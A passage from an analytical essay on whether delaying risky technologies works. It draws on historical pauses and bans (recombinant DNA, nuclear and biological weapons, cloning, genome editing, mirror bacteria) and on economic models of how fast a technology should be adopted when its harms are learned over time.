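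They also discuss a proposal by Parson and the physicist David Keith for two thresholds. Governments would forbid any intervention above a large size, allow experiments below a much smaller one, and decide how to treat those in between as knowledge grew. This would break the circle for a while. Eventually, though, researchers would need bigger tests to learn about bigger effects. Some tests might have to cover hundreds or thousands of kilometres, which would make them hard to distinguish from deployment.

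### Does capacity grow over the decades?

The history of the Office of Technology Assessment shows why we shouldn't assume that institutions will mature if given enough time. A defender of long delays could rely on that assumption to explain why pauses of only a few years have a patchy record. Congress created the office in 1972 to get its own advice on technology, independent of the president's agencies. Its board had six members from each party. Over two decades it produced about 750 studies, some of which influenced policy. In 1983, for example, it found little evidence that polygraphs worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them.

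In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut Congress's own budget ended the office's funding of about $22 million a year. Critics had complained that its reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still legally exists but has no staff. The Government Accountability Office, another congressional agency, later took up some of the work and set up a larger technology team in 2019. If the United States had delayed a technology for ten years starting in 1985 to let its capacity for assessment mature, the delay would have ended just as the office closed.

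Economists have found a more encouraging trend, which is that people spend proportionally more on safety as they get richer. Charles Jones explains why in *Life and Growth* (2016). Each extra dollar of consumption is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, but an extra year of life is worth more, because there is more to enjoy in it. In Jones's model, a year's consumption *c* gives a person utility

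u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where ū is a constant that makes life worth living and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Dividing this by the value of an extra unit of consumption gives the worth of a year of life. If γ is 2, that year is worth (ū × c − 1) times a year's consumption. With ū set at 5, someone who consumes one unit a year would give up four years' consumption for an extra year of life. Someone who consumes two units would give up nine.

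Actual spending fits the pattern. Americans spent about 5 per cent of national income on health care in 1950 and about 15 per cent in 2000. *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980* (Costa and Kahn, 2004) used the extra pay that American workers demanded for dangerous jobs to estimate the value people put on avoiding a death. The estimated value rose by 1.5 to 1.7 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income per person. Other economists have found smaller increases, some well below 1 per cent.

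Even the high estimate implies slow progress. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, they will be 22 per cent higher after a decade, and the value placed on avoiding a death will be about 37 per cent higher. After a three-year pause, that value will be only 10 per cent higher. People would then be somewhat more willing to pay for safety, but this would hardly change how they are governed.

Relying on wealth has two further problems. A transformative technology may be a main source of growth, in which case delaying it also delays the money for safety. A richer society may also be willing to pay more for safety without governing technology any better. Most of the growth in health spending pays for treating patients who already know they are ill, whereas technology governance has to prevent harm to people who don't yet know they are at risk. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment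 in 1972 and closed it in 1995, when Americans were far richer.

### Can weak institutions make good use of a delay?

All this gives some support to an objection to delay. The argument for delay assumes that institutions are too weak to govern a new technology, but the same institutions would have to use the delay to commission research, write rules and hire inspectors. Their weakness is a reason to doubt that they would do this well.

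The usual reply is that stopping something takes less skill than regulating it in detail. A town with no engineer can close a bridge without knowing how many lorries it can bear. In 2014, American officials halted a whole class of experiments by withholding funding, without first having to judge the danger of each virus and mutation.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because officials still have to decide what the class includes. Some researchers complained that the 2014 pause held up routine work on seasonal flu vaccines. Legislators who tried to restrict human cloning in the late 1990s faced the same problem. Broad bills threatened valuable medical research, and the narrow laws that some states and countries passed soon failed to cover new techniques.

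The reply helps to show that a weak government can begin a delay, but the third claim is about what happens afterwards, and closing a bridge doesn't repair it. Ending a delay well may take more skill than starting one, because somebody has to decide what is now safe enough. A government that can stop something but can't assess it will tend to leave it stopped, as happened with embryo research after its ethics board lapsed.

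How much a delay helps depends largely on why the institutions are weak. If they lack knowledge or staff, a delay can help, provided somebody pays for the research and the hiring. The town could use the closure to find an engineer. If officials are beholden to an industry or inattentive, a delay helps much less, as with the American halt on leaded petrol in 1925.

### What the successful pauses had in common

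The recombinant DNA pause is the only research pause that clearly succeeded, though the American funding pause of 2014 succeeded partly. Both stopped a limited set of experiments and left people free to study the risks in other ways. Both also gave a named group a specific job and were to end when that job was done. The flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 had a deadline but no such job, and nobody has ever been responsible for ending the informal halt on solar geoengineering.

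At Asilomar, most participants wanted the research to go ahead once it was safe, and they could adapt containment methods that already worked. The officials who ran the funding pause, by contrast, had to decide whether some experiments were worth doing at all, and they had no comparable way to measure the risk. Their pause produced a procedure, but later officials discarded it.

These lessons come from very few cases. Writing in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* in 2015, the law professor Hank Greely thought a couple of examples were too few to draw any conclusion about how well the Asilomar process works. The pauses that went well may also have had easier problems to solve. Berg and his colleagues had a rich funding agency that could write the rules and attach them to its grants, and a hazard that could be contained in a laboratory. If a technology's harms appear only once millions of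 people are using it, researchers may have no contained setting in which to study them during a delay.

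## Checking whether a delay can be enforced

A pause with a clear purpose and a competent committee can still fail if somebody carries on with the work. The fourth claim is that this won't happen often enough to matter. The recombinant DNA pause is an encouraging precedent, but the scientists who waited in 1974 lost only a few months and had no enemies to fear. Waiting is much harder when a technology could bring wealth or military power.

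### Von Neumann's objection

John von Neumann, who had helped to design the atomic bomb, thought lasting prohibition was close to impossible. In his 1955 Fortune essay *Can we survive technology*, he argued that the sciences depend on each other so closely that suppressing one technology would eventually mean suppressing them all. He also argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". His evidence was that governments had worked hard to separate secret military research from open research, but had managed it for perhaps five years at a time.

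Von Neumann also argued that a ban on a harmful technique with military uses has to cover the whole world, because a country that breaks the ban gains an advantage over countries that keep it. But in his view, an authority strong enough to enforce the ban everywhere could exist only if countries had already settled their worst conflicts. Finally, he thought that prohibition went against the spirit of industrial society, and that people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened.

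The argument about incentives is hard to answer because it doesn't depend on how any particular science works. The claim about lions and lambs is too sweeping. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons share much of their equipment, but *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a civil programme makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Both effects exist largely because governments worried about the overlap from the start and adopted policies to deal with it.

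Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, replies that von Neumann did concede that people could keep useful and harmful work apart for a few years. Clancy argues that even that much time could be valuable if better defences are about to arrive.

### Technologies that countries gave up

Maas's survey in Verfassungsblog is the main collection of evidence against von Neumann. It lists dozens of technologies that governments considered and then dropped, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered.

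Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than people expected. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s (Vermeer 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate*, counts 31 countries that at least explored the idea, 17 that launched a programme and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. Of the countries that launched a programme, 59 per cent succeeded. For anyone worried about a determined builder, that figure is more relevant than the 68 per cent of all 31 countries that never got a bomb, because 14 of those 21 countries never launched a programme.

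Even these counts involve judgement. The political scientist Jacques Hymans removed Argentina from another list of countries that had pursued the bomb, because his research showed that Argentina never had a weapons project.

Fear of what the technology might do to the world was rarely the main reason for stopping. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programs under American pressure. Sweden had doubts about the cost and military value of the weapons. Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which was force rather than restraint. The motives behind Maas's other examples are similarly mixed.

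| Technology | What happened | Likely main motives | Restraint for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in about 20 countries | Governments explored them or began work, then stopped | Alliances, foreign pressure, cost | Rarely |
| Radiological weapons | The US, Britain and the Soviet Union studied scattering radioactive dust, then dropped it | Doubts about usefulness; the material decayed in storage and nuclear bombs did more damage | Mostly not |
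| Weather warfare | The US seeded clouds over Indochina from 1967 to 1972 | Uncertain results, then public exposure | Partly |
| Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb | The physicist's design, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, stayed on paper | No military use, since far smaller bombs could destroy any city | Mostly not |

Maas credits treaties with ending the weather programmes, but the American flights stopped in 1972, five years before countries signed a treaty against hostile weather modification. The treaty may still have discouraged anyone from starting again. It also avoids the problem von Neumann saw in separating harmful technologies from useful ones, since it bans a hostile use and leaves farmers free to seed clouds for rain.

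These cases are good evidence against the idea that countries build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence that danger will lead a country to give up something it badly wants. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to establish, and that concern about risk, treaties or public opinion seems to have been decisive in only a few cases.

A country that gives up a programme can also sometimes restart it easily. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative found that countries with more of the relevant nuclear capability were more likely to seek and acquire the bomb, but also more likely to abandon a programme, because they could easily restart it. Some apparent restraint is therefore a decision to wait while keeping the ability to acquire the technology.

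### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, with consultants led by David Lilienthal, how the world might control atomic energy. Their report described the same problem that later worried von Neumann. According to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*, they saw "no prospect for security" in agreements that outlawed atomic weapons and relied only on inspection. The same plant could serve peaceful and military purposes, so an inspector would have to guess at a government's intentions. The committee proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any such plant under national control would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

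Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, kept most of it but added penalties. According to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, he wanted punishment to be "immediate and certain", with no country able to veto it in the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

The Soviet Union refused. According to Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War*, the plan would have stopped the Soviet programme while leaving the United States with decisive nuclear superiority until everyone had agreed the details. Soviet negotiators wanted disarmament first, so each side was asking the other to take the bigger risk at the start.

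Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the negotiations from 1944 to 1951. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that they concluded Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics eroded support. They also found that the shock of the bomb briefly led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Better terms might not have been enough, though, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke.

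The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty did much better. One explanation in Hatz is that the two superpowers could by then destroy each other, and both gained by keeping more countries from getting the bomb. The treaty also let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it for the time being. The Baruch Plan would have required a government to give up a weapon that its rival had already used, whereas the later treaty mostly required countries without the bomb to remain without it, often under a superpower's protection.

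### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Safety was one concern, but his advisers also doubted that the weapons were worth having alongside nuclear ones, and they feared that poorer countries could copy them cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention, agreed in 1972 and in force from 1975, bans developing, making and stockpiling the weapons but allows work on germs for peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union could block action there with the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

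The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. From the early 1970s Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business, worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Much of the detail came from scientists who defected after 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

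The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty gave neither side a way to check. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets.

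This case is the strongest support for von Neumann. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and it doesn't need a large or unusual building. The treaty had some value, since no government now openly claims a right to have biological weapons and a suspected violator has to hide its work, but it failed to stop the country that most wanted to continue.

### Human cloning and heritable genome editing

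Scottish researchers announced in February 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private researchers to hold off. Many countries later banned human cloning. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, because governments disagreed about whether to allow cloned embryos for research.

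Nearly 30 years after Dolly the sheep was born, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned person. Biology was an obstacle, but probably not an absolute one. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned two monkeys, after transferring 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers. A similar success rate in people would mean many failed pregnancies and perhaps sick or dying babies, so safety was a reason for restraint. Most people also found the idea repellent, and few would-be parents needed it. It is hard to say which of these mattered most. But a ban on something few people want is not a demanding test of whether a delay can be enforced.

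Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. Scientists called for a moratorium on such editing soon after the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it practical. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the next year. Doctors already had safer ways to keep a father with HIV from infecting his child, so the girls had little to gain. Vermeer notes that the work violated Chinese ministry regulations, and that other researchers knew about it and did not stop it. A court sentenced He to three years in prison.

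The scandal did not produce a stronger agreement. Prominent scientists called for a global moratorium in 2019, but other leading researchers said it was unnecessary and unhelpful. American and British scientific academies and the World Health Organization then recommended conditions and oversight instead. Many national laws are stricter than these recommendations. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions.

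Commercial interest has grown since then. In 2025 three professional and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, while an American start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether it could be made safe. The company says it won't proceed unless the research shows that heritable editing is safe, but investors who have paid for years of research may press for permission to use the results.

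Whether the restraint on editing human embryos has failed depends on how much one breach matters. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, but it did not quickly lead to many others, and his imprisonment probably deterred some imitators. If he had released an organism that could reproduce in the wild, that single breach would have been enough to defeat the effort.

### Mirror-image bacteria

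Mirror-image bacteria would be living things of that sort. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria mostly recognise molecules by their shape, so they might not work against it. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that much of Earth's plant and animal life could be vulnerable to infection, and that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

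In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in the journal *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They said that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that the dangers were not extraordinary. Some were giving up their own goals, including Adamala and Glass, who say in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had begun work on a mirror cell around 2018 and now oppose it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the signatories believed that no one was still actively trying to make mirror bacteria.

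Mirror life is a rare case of a technology being delayed plainly for safety. The delay has been easy so far because nobody has had to give up large profits or fall behind a rival. The WHO puts the ability to create mirror life at least ten years away, and sees few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity. Factories might one day use mirror bacteria to produce mirror-image drugs, but chemists could probably make enough of these drugs without the bacteria.

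By 2026 the restraint on mirror life had gained support but still rested largely on voluntary commitments. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a moratorium, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy had refused to fund attempts to create mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested an international code of conduct as a first step towards stronger government action. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board, quoted by Science Focus, concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of its basic parts.

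The main dispute is about how early to stop. Mirror-image molecules cannot reproduce, and they might be useful as longer-lasting drugs. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would help chemists make such drugs but would also bring a living mirror cell much closer. Some scientists want to set the limit at the ribosome. A later limit would keep more of the benefits but leave less time to notice that somebody was about to cross it.

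Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some researchers may still try to create it, because they reject the warnings or believe they can contain the organism. A government might also see it as a weapon. They recommend that the United States work openly with China and other scientific powers, and promise never to build mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so. This promise makes sense, though it would be foolish for most weapons, because a second mirror bacterium would offer no protection against the first.

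### Conditions that favour lasting restraint

A delay seems easier to enforce when few people can build the technology, outsiders can see the facilities, there is little money to be made while developing it, and the profession strongly disapproves of it. Maas's essay adds a few other conditions, including public aversion and having one institution in charge of the whole line of work.

| Case | Few producers | Visible facilities | Little profit on the way | Strong professional norms | Result so far |
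|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | No, reactors sell power | Weak inside weapons programmes | Ten countries built them |
| Biological weapons | No, many laboratories have the skills | No | No, similar work makes vaccines | Did not stop Soviet scientists | A huge secret programme |
| Human cloning | No | No | Largely | Yes | No confirmed case |
| Heritable editing | No | No | Less so as investors arrive | Yes, but divided on a moratorium | Three children from one known breach |
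| Mirror bacteria | Yes, for now | No | Partly, since mirror molecules may be useful | Yes | Hardly tested |

The number of producers matters because a delay needs all of them to comply. If each independently has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the delay in any year, the chance that *n* producers all comply for *T* years is 0.99^(n×T). A ten-year delay then has about a 60 per cent chance of holding with five producers, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance with 100. In practice, producers' decisions are not independent, since one violation can provoke others and a heavy punishment can deter them, but the number of producers would still matter a great deal.

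Other countries can more easily act before the work is finished if they can see it. According to Vipin Narang, a political scientist quoted by MIT News, South Africa was the only country to hide a nuclear weapons programme until it had a bomb. Other countries could not prove the existence of Biopreparat's much larger biological weapons programme in the Soviet Union for well over a decade. But seeing a plant is not enough when nobody can make its owner stop. The United States expected the Soviet Union to build a nuclear bomb eventually and had no acceptable way to prevent it.

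Professional norms work best on scientists who need journals, grants and their colleagues' respect. Biopreparat's scientists worked for a state that paid them in secret, so foreign disapproval had little effect on them. Norms also depend on people acting when they learn of a planned violation, and the researchers who knew about He's plans did not act.

The evidence for these conditions is weak. They come from the same handful of cases they are supposed to explain, and the restraint on human cloning seems to have held without two of them, though cloning may simply have been unattractive. Profit is probably the most important condition for a civilian technology, because it gives thousands of people a reason to look for ways around the rules.

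### When only some people wait

A partial delay can be worse than none, partly because work may move to less careful people. If the most cautious company stops, its customers and engineers may go to a competitor, which then has more influence over how the technology develops.

There is good evidence that restrictions move work elsewhere. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s slowed its spread, but determined users still obtained it. Vermeer reports some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals not subject to such rules. The controls also left weak "export-grade" encryption in common standards, which caused security flaws decades later. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern found that after President Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, American output in the field fell 35 to 40 per cent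 below what they would have expected. Output recovered after 2003, partly because American scientists collaborated with researchers abroad.

Evidence that work moves to less careful countries is harder to find. While the United States restricted federal funding for embryo research, Britain licensed such research strictly, so work that moved there was still regulated. A clearer example is the New York doctor John Zhang, who in 2016 announced the birth of a baby with DNA from three people. He had transferred the embryo in Mexico, where he said there were no rules, because American regulators had not approved the procedure. The Soviet biological weapons programme is weaker evidence because, although it grew after the Americans stopped theirs, it had existed since the 1920s and might have grown anyway.

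The other danger is that progress builds up during a delay and comes out all at once. This can happen if a rule stops the final step while people keep improving everything that leads to it. Suppose a technology needs ten advances, four already exist, and researchers make one a year. Without a delay, regulators would see six successive stages. If a six-year ban covers only the finished product, all ten advances could be ready the day it ends, and regulators would face the complete technology with no experience of the stages in between.

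Nuclear testing is the best historical example. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. It tested 34 times in 1958, not at all in the next two years, 59 times in 1961 and 79 times in 1962. Its total for the four years after 1958 was 138, almost exactly the 136 it would have reached at the 1958 rate. That rate is an imperfect baseline, because 1958 was an unusually busy year in which both sides hurried to test before the pause. The Berlin crisis also gave Soviet leaders a reason to show force in 1961.

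Apart from this case, the evidence for a sudden release is mostly theoretical. Recombinant DNA research resumed in 1975 without one, probably because the pause was short and the new rules let experiments restart according to their level of risk. A long ban on mirror bacteria would be more vulnerable to a sudden release, because biologists are also learning to build ordinary cells from scratch. If they succeed while chemists keep making mirror-image parts, the last step to making mirror bacteria could become much shorter without anyone breaking the ban.

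## Setting the pace of adoption when harms are learned over time

A government can allow a little use of a technology at first and more later, rather than banning it or leaving everyone free to use it. This spares regulators the sudden release that can follow a long ban, and gives people time to find out how dangerous the technology is before most of the economy depends on it. Economists have reached different answers about how fast use should grow, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

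### What waiting for information is worth

Suppose a government can build a dam this decade or next, and can never remove it. In its first decade the dam would bring in $3 billion. After that, there is a 70 per cent chance it would be worth $10 billion and a 30 per cent chance it would destroy a fishery and be worth minus $15 billion. If nobody will learn more about the fishery, building now is worth 3 + 7 − 4.5, or $5.5 billion, and building later is worth $2.5 billion, so the government should build now.

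If biologists will settle the question within the decade, the government can wait and build only if the answer is favorable. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × $10 billion, or $7 billion, which is $4.5 billion more than building now. This difference is the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible action. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974.

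Irreversibility doesn't always justify waiting. If the dam brought in $5 billion in its first decade, building now would be worth $7.5 billion and would still be the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher never denied that building now can be better. The quasi-option value only corrects the mistake of ignoring what people will learn.

In the dam example, biologists could study the fishery without a dam. This is learning by waiting, in which people find out about a harm over time without using the technology more. In learning by doing, they find out by using the technology on a larger scale.

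### A model of learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster" in the model). If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to stop using AI language models even after it became clear that these harmed students' learning.

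Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at random, at a rate of λ a year. Each year without a disaster therefore makes people more confident that there won't be one. If μ is the probability they assign to a disaster, then after *t* years without one, the odds μ/(1 − μ) fall to e^(−λt) times their initial value.

A planner acting for society as a whole should switch a sector to the new technology when

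αR − 1 > μλη × [1/(ρ − g_old) + (δ − α)R/(ρ − g_new)].

This is their condition with every term divided by the old technology's quality, so one unit is one year of the old technology's output.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| R | Quality of the new technology divided by quality of the old | 1.25 at first |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| δ | Yearly damage in the sector after a disaster, per unit of the new technology's quality | Varies by sector, from 1 upwards |
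| μ | Belief that there will be a disaster | 40 per cent at first |
| λ | Yearly rate at which a disaster arrives, if there is going to be one | 0.1 |
| η | Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 0.5 |
| ρ | Discount rate, at which future output loses value | 5 per cent |
| g_old, g_new | Yearly growth in the quality of each technology | 2 and 3 per cent |

The left side is what the sector gains this year by using the better technology. The right side is the expected loss from being trapped. A disaster strikes this year with probability about μλ, and the sector then cannot switch back with probability η. If it is trapped, it loses the output it could have had from the old technology, worth 1/(ρ − g_old), and forever suffers any damage in excess of the new technology's own output. The model assumes that damage is at least as large as output (δ ≥ α), so any sector that can switch back after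 a disaster will do so.

Adoption should start slowly because the gain is small at first and the estimated probability of disaster is high. As the technology improves and no disaster occurs, the gain grows and the probability falls, so more sectors meet the condition for adoption, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption usually speeds up later because, once the probability is low, halving it allows adoption in sectors with roughly twice the excess damage.

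### A worked example

With the values in the table, a sector gains 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 from the new technology in the first year. The yearly chance of being trapped is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02. In a sector where δ is 1, damage would cancel out everything the new technology produced, so a trapped sector would in effect lose its old output for good. That lost output is worth 1/0.03 = 33.3, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 33.3 = 0.67. This is much more than the gain of 0.25, so even the safest sector should wait.

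Rearranging the condition gives a cut-off, L, and sectors with damage below it should adopt:

L = α + (ρ − g_new)/R × [(αR − 1)/(μλη) − 1/(ρ − g_old)].

At the start this is 1 + 0.016 × (12.5 − 33.3), or about 0.67, which is lower than the damage in any sector.

For the belief to fall from 40 to 10 per cent, the odds must fall by a factor of six, from 2/3 to 1/9. This takes ln 6 ÷ 0.1, or about 17.9 years. By then the new technology is 1.495 times as good as the old, and the yearly chance of being trapped has fallen to 0.005. The cut-off is 1 + 0.0134 × (99.1 − 33.3), or about 1.88.

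If the new technology grows by 4 per cent a year instead of 3, it will be 1.79 times as good as the old after 17.9 years, but the cut-off will be only about 1.70. The yearly gain rises from 0.50 to 0.79, but the expected loss for each unit of damage above 1 rises from 0.37 to 0.89, because the damage grows along with the technology and discounting shrinks it less. Waiting also gives up a smaller share of the technology's total value, since one year of output is 2 per cent of that value at 3 per cent growth and only 1 per cent at 4 per cent.

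Suppose damage is spread evenly across sectors, from one to five times output. The two growth rates then compare as follows.

| | New technology grows by 3 per cent | New technology grows by 4 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| First sector adopts | Year 8.7 | Year 6.6 |
| Cut-off in year 12.5 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Cut-off in year 17.9 | 1.88 | 1.70 |
| Share of sectors using it in year 17.9 | 22 per cent | 17 per cent |
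| Last sector adopts | About year 29 | About year 32 |

Faster growth speeds up adoption at first, because the technology becomes worth using sooner, but slows it later. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that this slowing always occurs eventually if damage is large. If damage is smaller than output, faster growth justifies faster adoption throughout, because even a sector that could not stop using the technology would produce more than the damage it caused.

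Growth has a modest effect in this example, but a much larger one in Acemoglu and Lensman's. They assume an initial 20 per cent probability of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years for it to arrive and a discount rate of 4 per cent. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Adoption is slow partly because they assume that the two technologies start out equally good. At the lower growth rate, the new one is only 27 per cent better after 40 years, so society loses little by waiting.

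The difference between 40 and 60 years arises largely because the growth rate of 3.8 per cent is so close to the discount rate of 4 per cent. At that growth rate, the present value of permanent damage is 1/0.002, or 500, times the first year's damage, compared with 71 times at the lower growth rate. If a trapped sector could free itself after 20 years, the multiples would be about 20 and 17, and the growth rate would hardly matter. The surprising result therefore depends on the sector staying trapped forever, which is a strong assumption for any harm short of extinction.

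In this model, private firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. In year 17.9 of the example, a firm that would bear 1.5 of a total damage of 3 would adopt, although waiting would be better for society. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from spreading disinformation that would be disastrous for a democracy, so one of the most dangerous uses might come first. A single tax on all sectors can't fix the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, as one alternative, letting sectors with low damage choose when to adopt and making the others wait until a set date. Their model therefore supports delaying all uses only while even the safest aren't worth the risk, a period of nearly nine years in the example.

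### When people learn only by using the technology

In this model, the belief in disaster falls at the same rate whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. The timing of adoption depends heavily on that assumption. If nobody in the example learned anything without using the technology, the belief would stay at 40 per cent, and the first sector would adopt in about year 29 instead of year 9. It would adopt then only because the technology had improved so much, and people would know no more about the danger than they did at the start.

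Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, the chance of detecting a real harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses the technology. Full use therefore reveals for certain whether there is a harm, and no use reveals nothing.

Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, the possible harm causes a loss of 4 per period, and society values the second period at 0.9 of the first. With no chance to learn, society should adopt only if it thinks the harm is less than 25 per cent likely. At a likelihood of 35 per cent, full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 4, or −0.4. But if adoption is reversible, society can stop if it finds a harm and carry on if it doesn't, which adds 0.9 × 0.65, or 0.585. The total is about 0.19, so society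 should adopt the technology to find out whether it is harmful. With these numbers, adoption is worthwhile up to a likelihood of about 39 per cent.

Laboratory research can reverse this result. If a laboratory were certain to detect the harm during the first period, society could skip the risky trial and keep the whole 0.585. If it detected a real harm only half the time, waiting would be worth 0.11, which is less than 0.19. Waiting becomes the better choice once the laboratory would catch a real harm about 58 per cent of the time. Which of the two models is right therefore depends partly on how well laboratories detect harm, which will vary from one technology to another.

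If adoption is irreversible, full adoption at a 35 per cent likelihood of harm has an expected value of −0.76, because society would have to live with any harm it discovered. Partial adoption can still make sense. At a likelihood of 20 per cent, a society that learns by doing should start with about 69 per cent adoption, while one that can't learn would adopt fully. At 26 per cent, the society that learns should start with about 47 per cent, while the one that can't would not adopt at all. The table shows the general pattern Gans found.

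| How people learn | Effect on early adoption if it is reversible | Effect on early adoption if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Faster | Slower if society already favoured adopting; possibly faster if it didn't |
| By waiting, for example in a laboratory | None | Slower if society already favoured adopting; none if it didn't |

Gans expects laboratory learning to work for drugs, medical treatments, building materials and many other physical products, because they behave much the same inside and outside the laboratory. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but change behaviour more widely once millions of people use it.

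Fisher and Hanemann had a similar argument with other economists in the 1980s. They agreed that an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. But they thought that uncertainty about environmental damage was usually different, because biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. That is a fair point about damage to something that already exists, but it is weaker for a new synthetic chemical, which isn't in the environment until people use it.

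If a small trial reveals most of what people need to know about a technology, there is no need to choose between full adoption and none. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models the chance of learning as rising quickly with the first few users and more slowly after that. Suppose 10,000 users would be enough to learn for certain, and the chance with fewer users is the square root of their share of 10,000. Then 2,500 users give a 50 per cent chance. Financial regulators already use limited trials. In 2015, Britain began letting firms test products on small numbers of customers under supervision, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea.

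Small trials miss rare harms. The officials who stopped the American swine flu programme in 1976 knew of only about one case of nerve disease for every 370,000 people vaccinated. At that rate, a trial of 30,000 people would have had less than a 10% chance of including even one case.

Gans doesn't recommend adopting new technologies as fast as possible, though his argument is sometimes taken as a case for doing so. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024) calls for more small-scale experiments, which would identify harms while people could still limit the damage.

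### An adaptive speed limit

Most technologies probably involve both kinds of learning, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in one model. Each year, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. The firm learns both as the scale increases and as time passes. The regulator learns too, but may know less than the firm. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or receives more of the gains.

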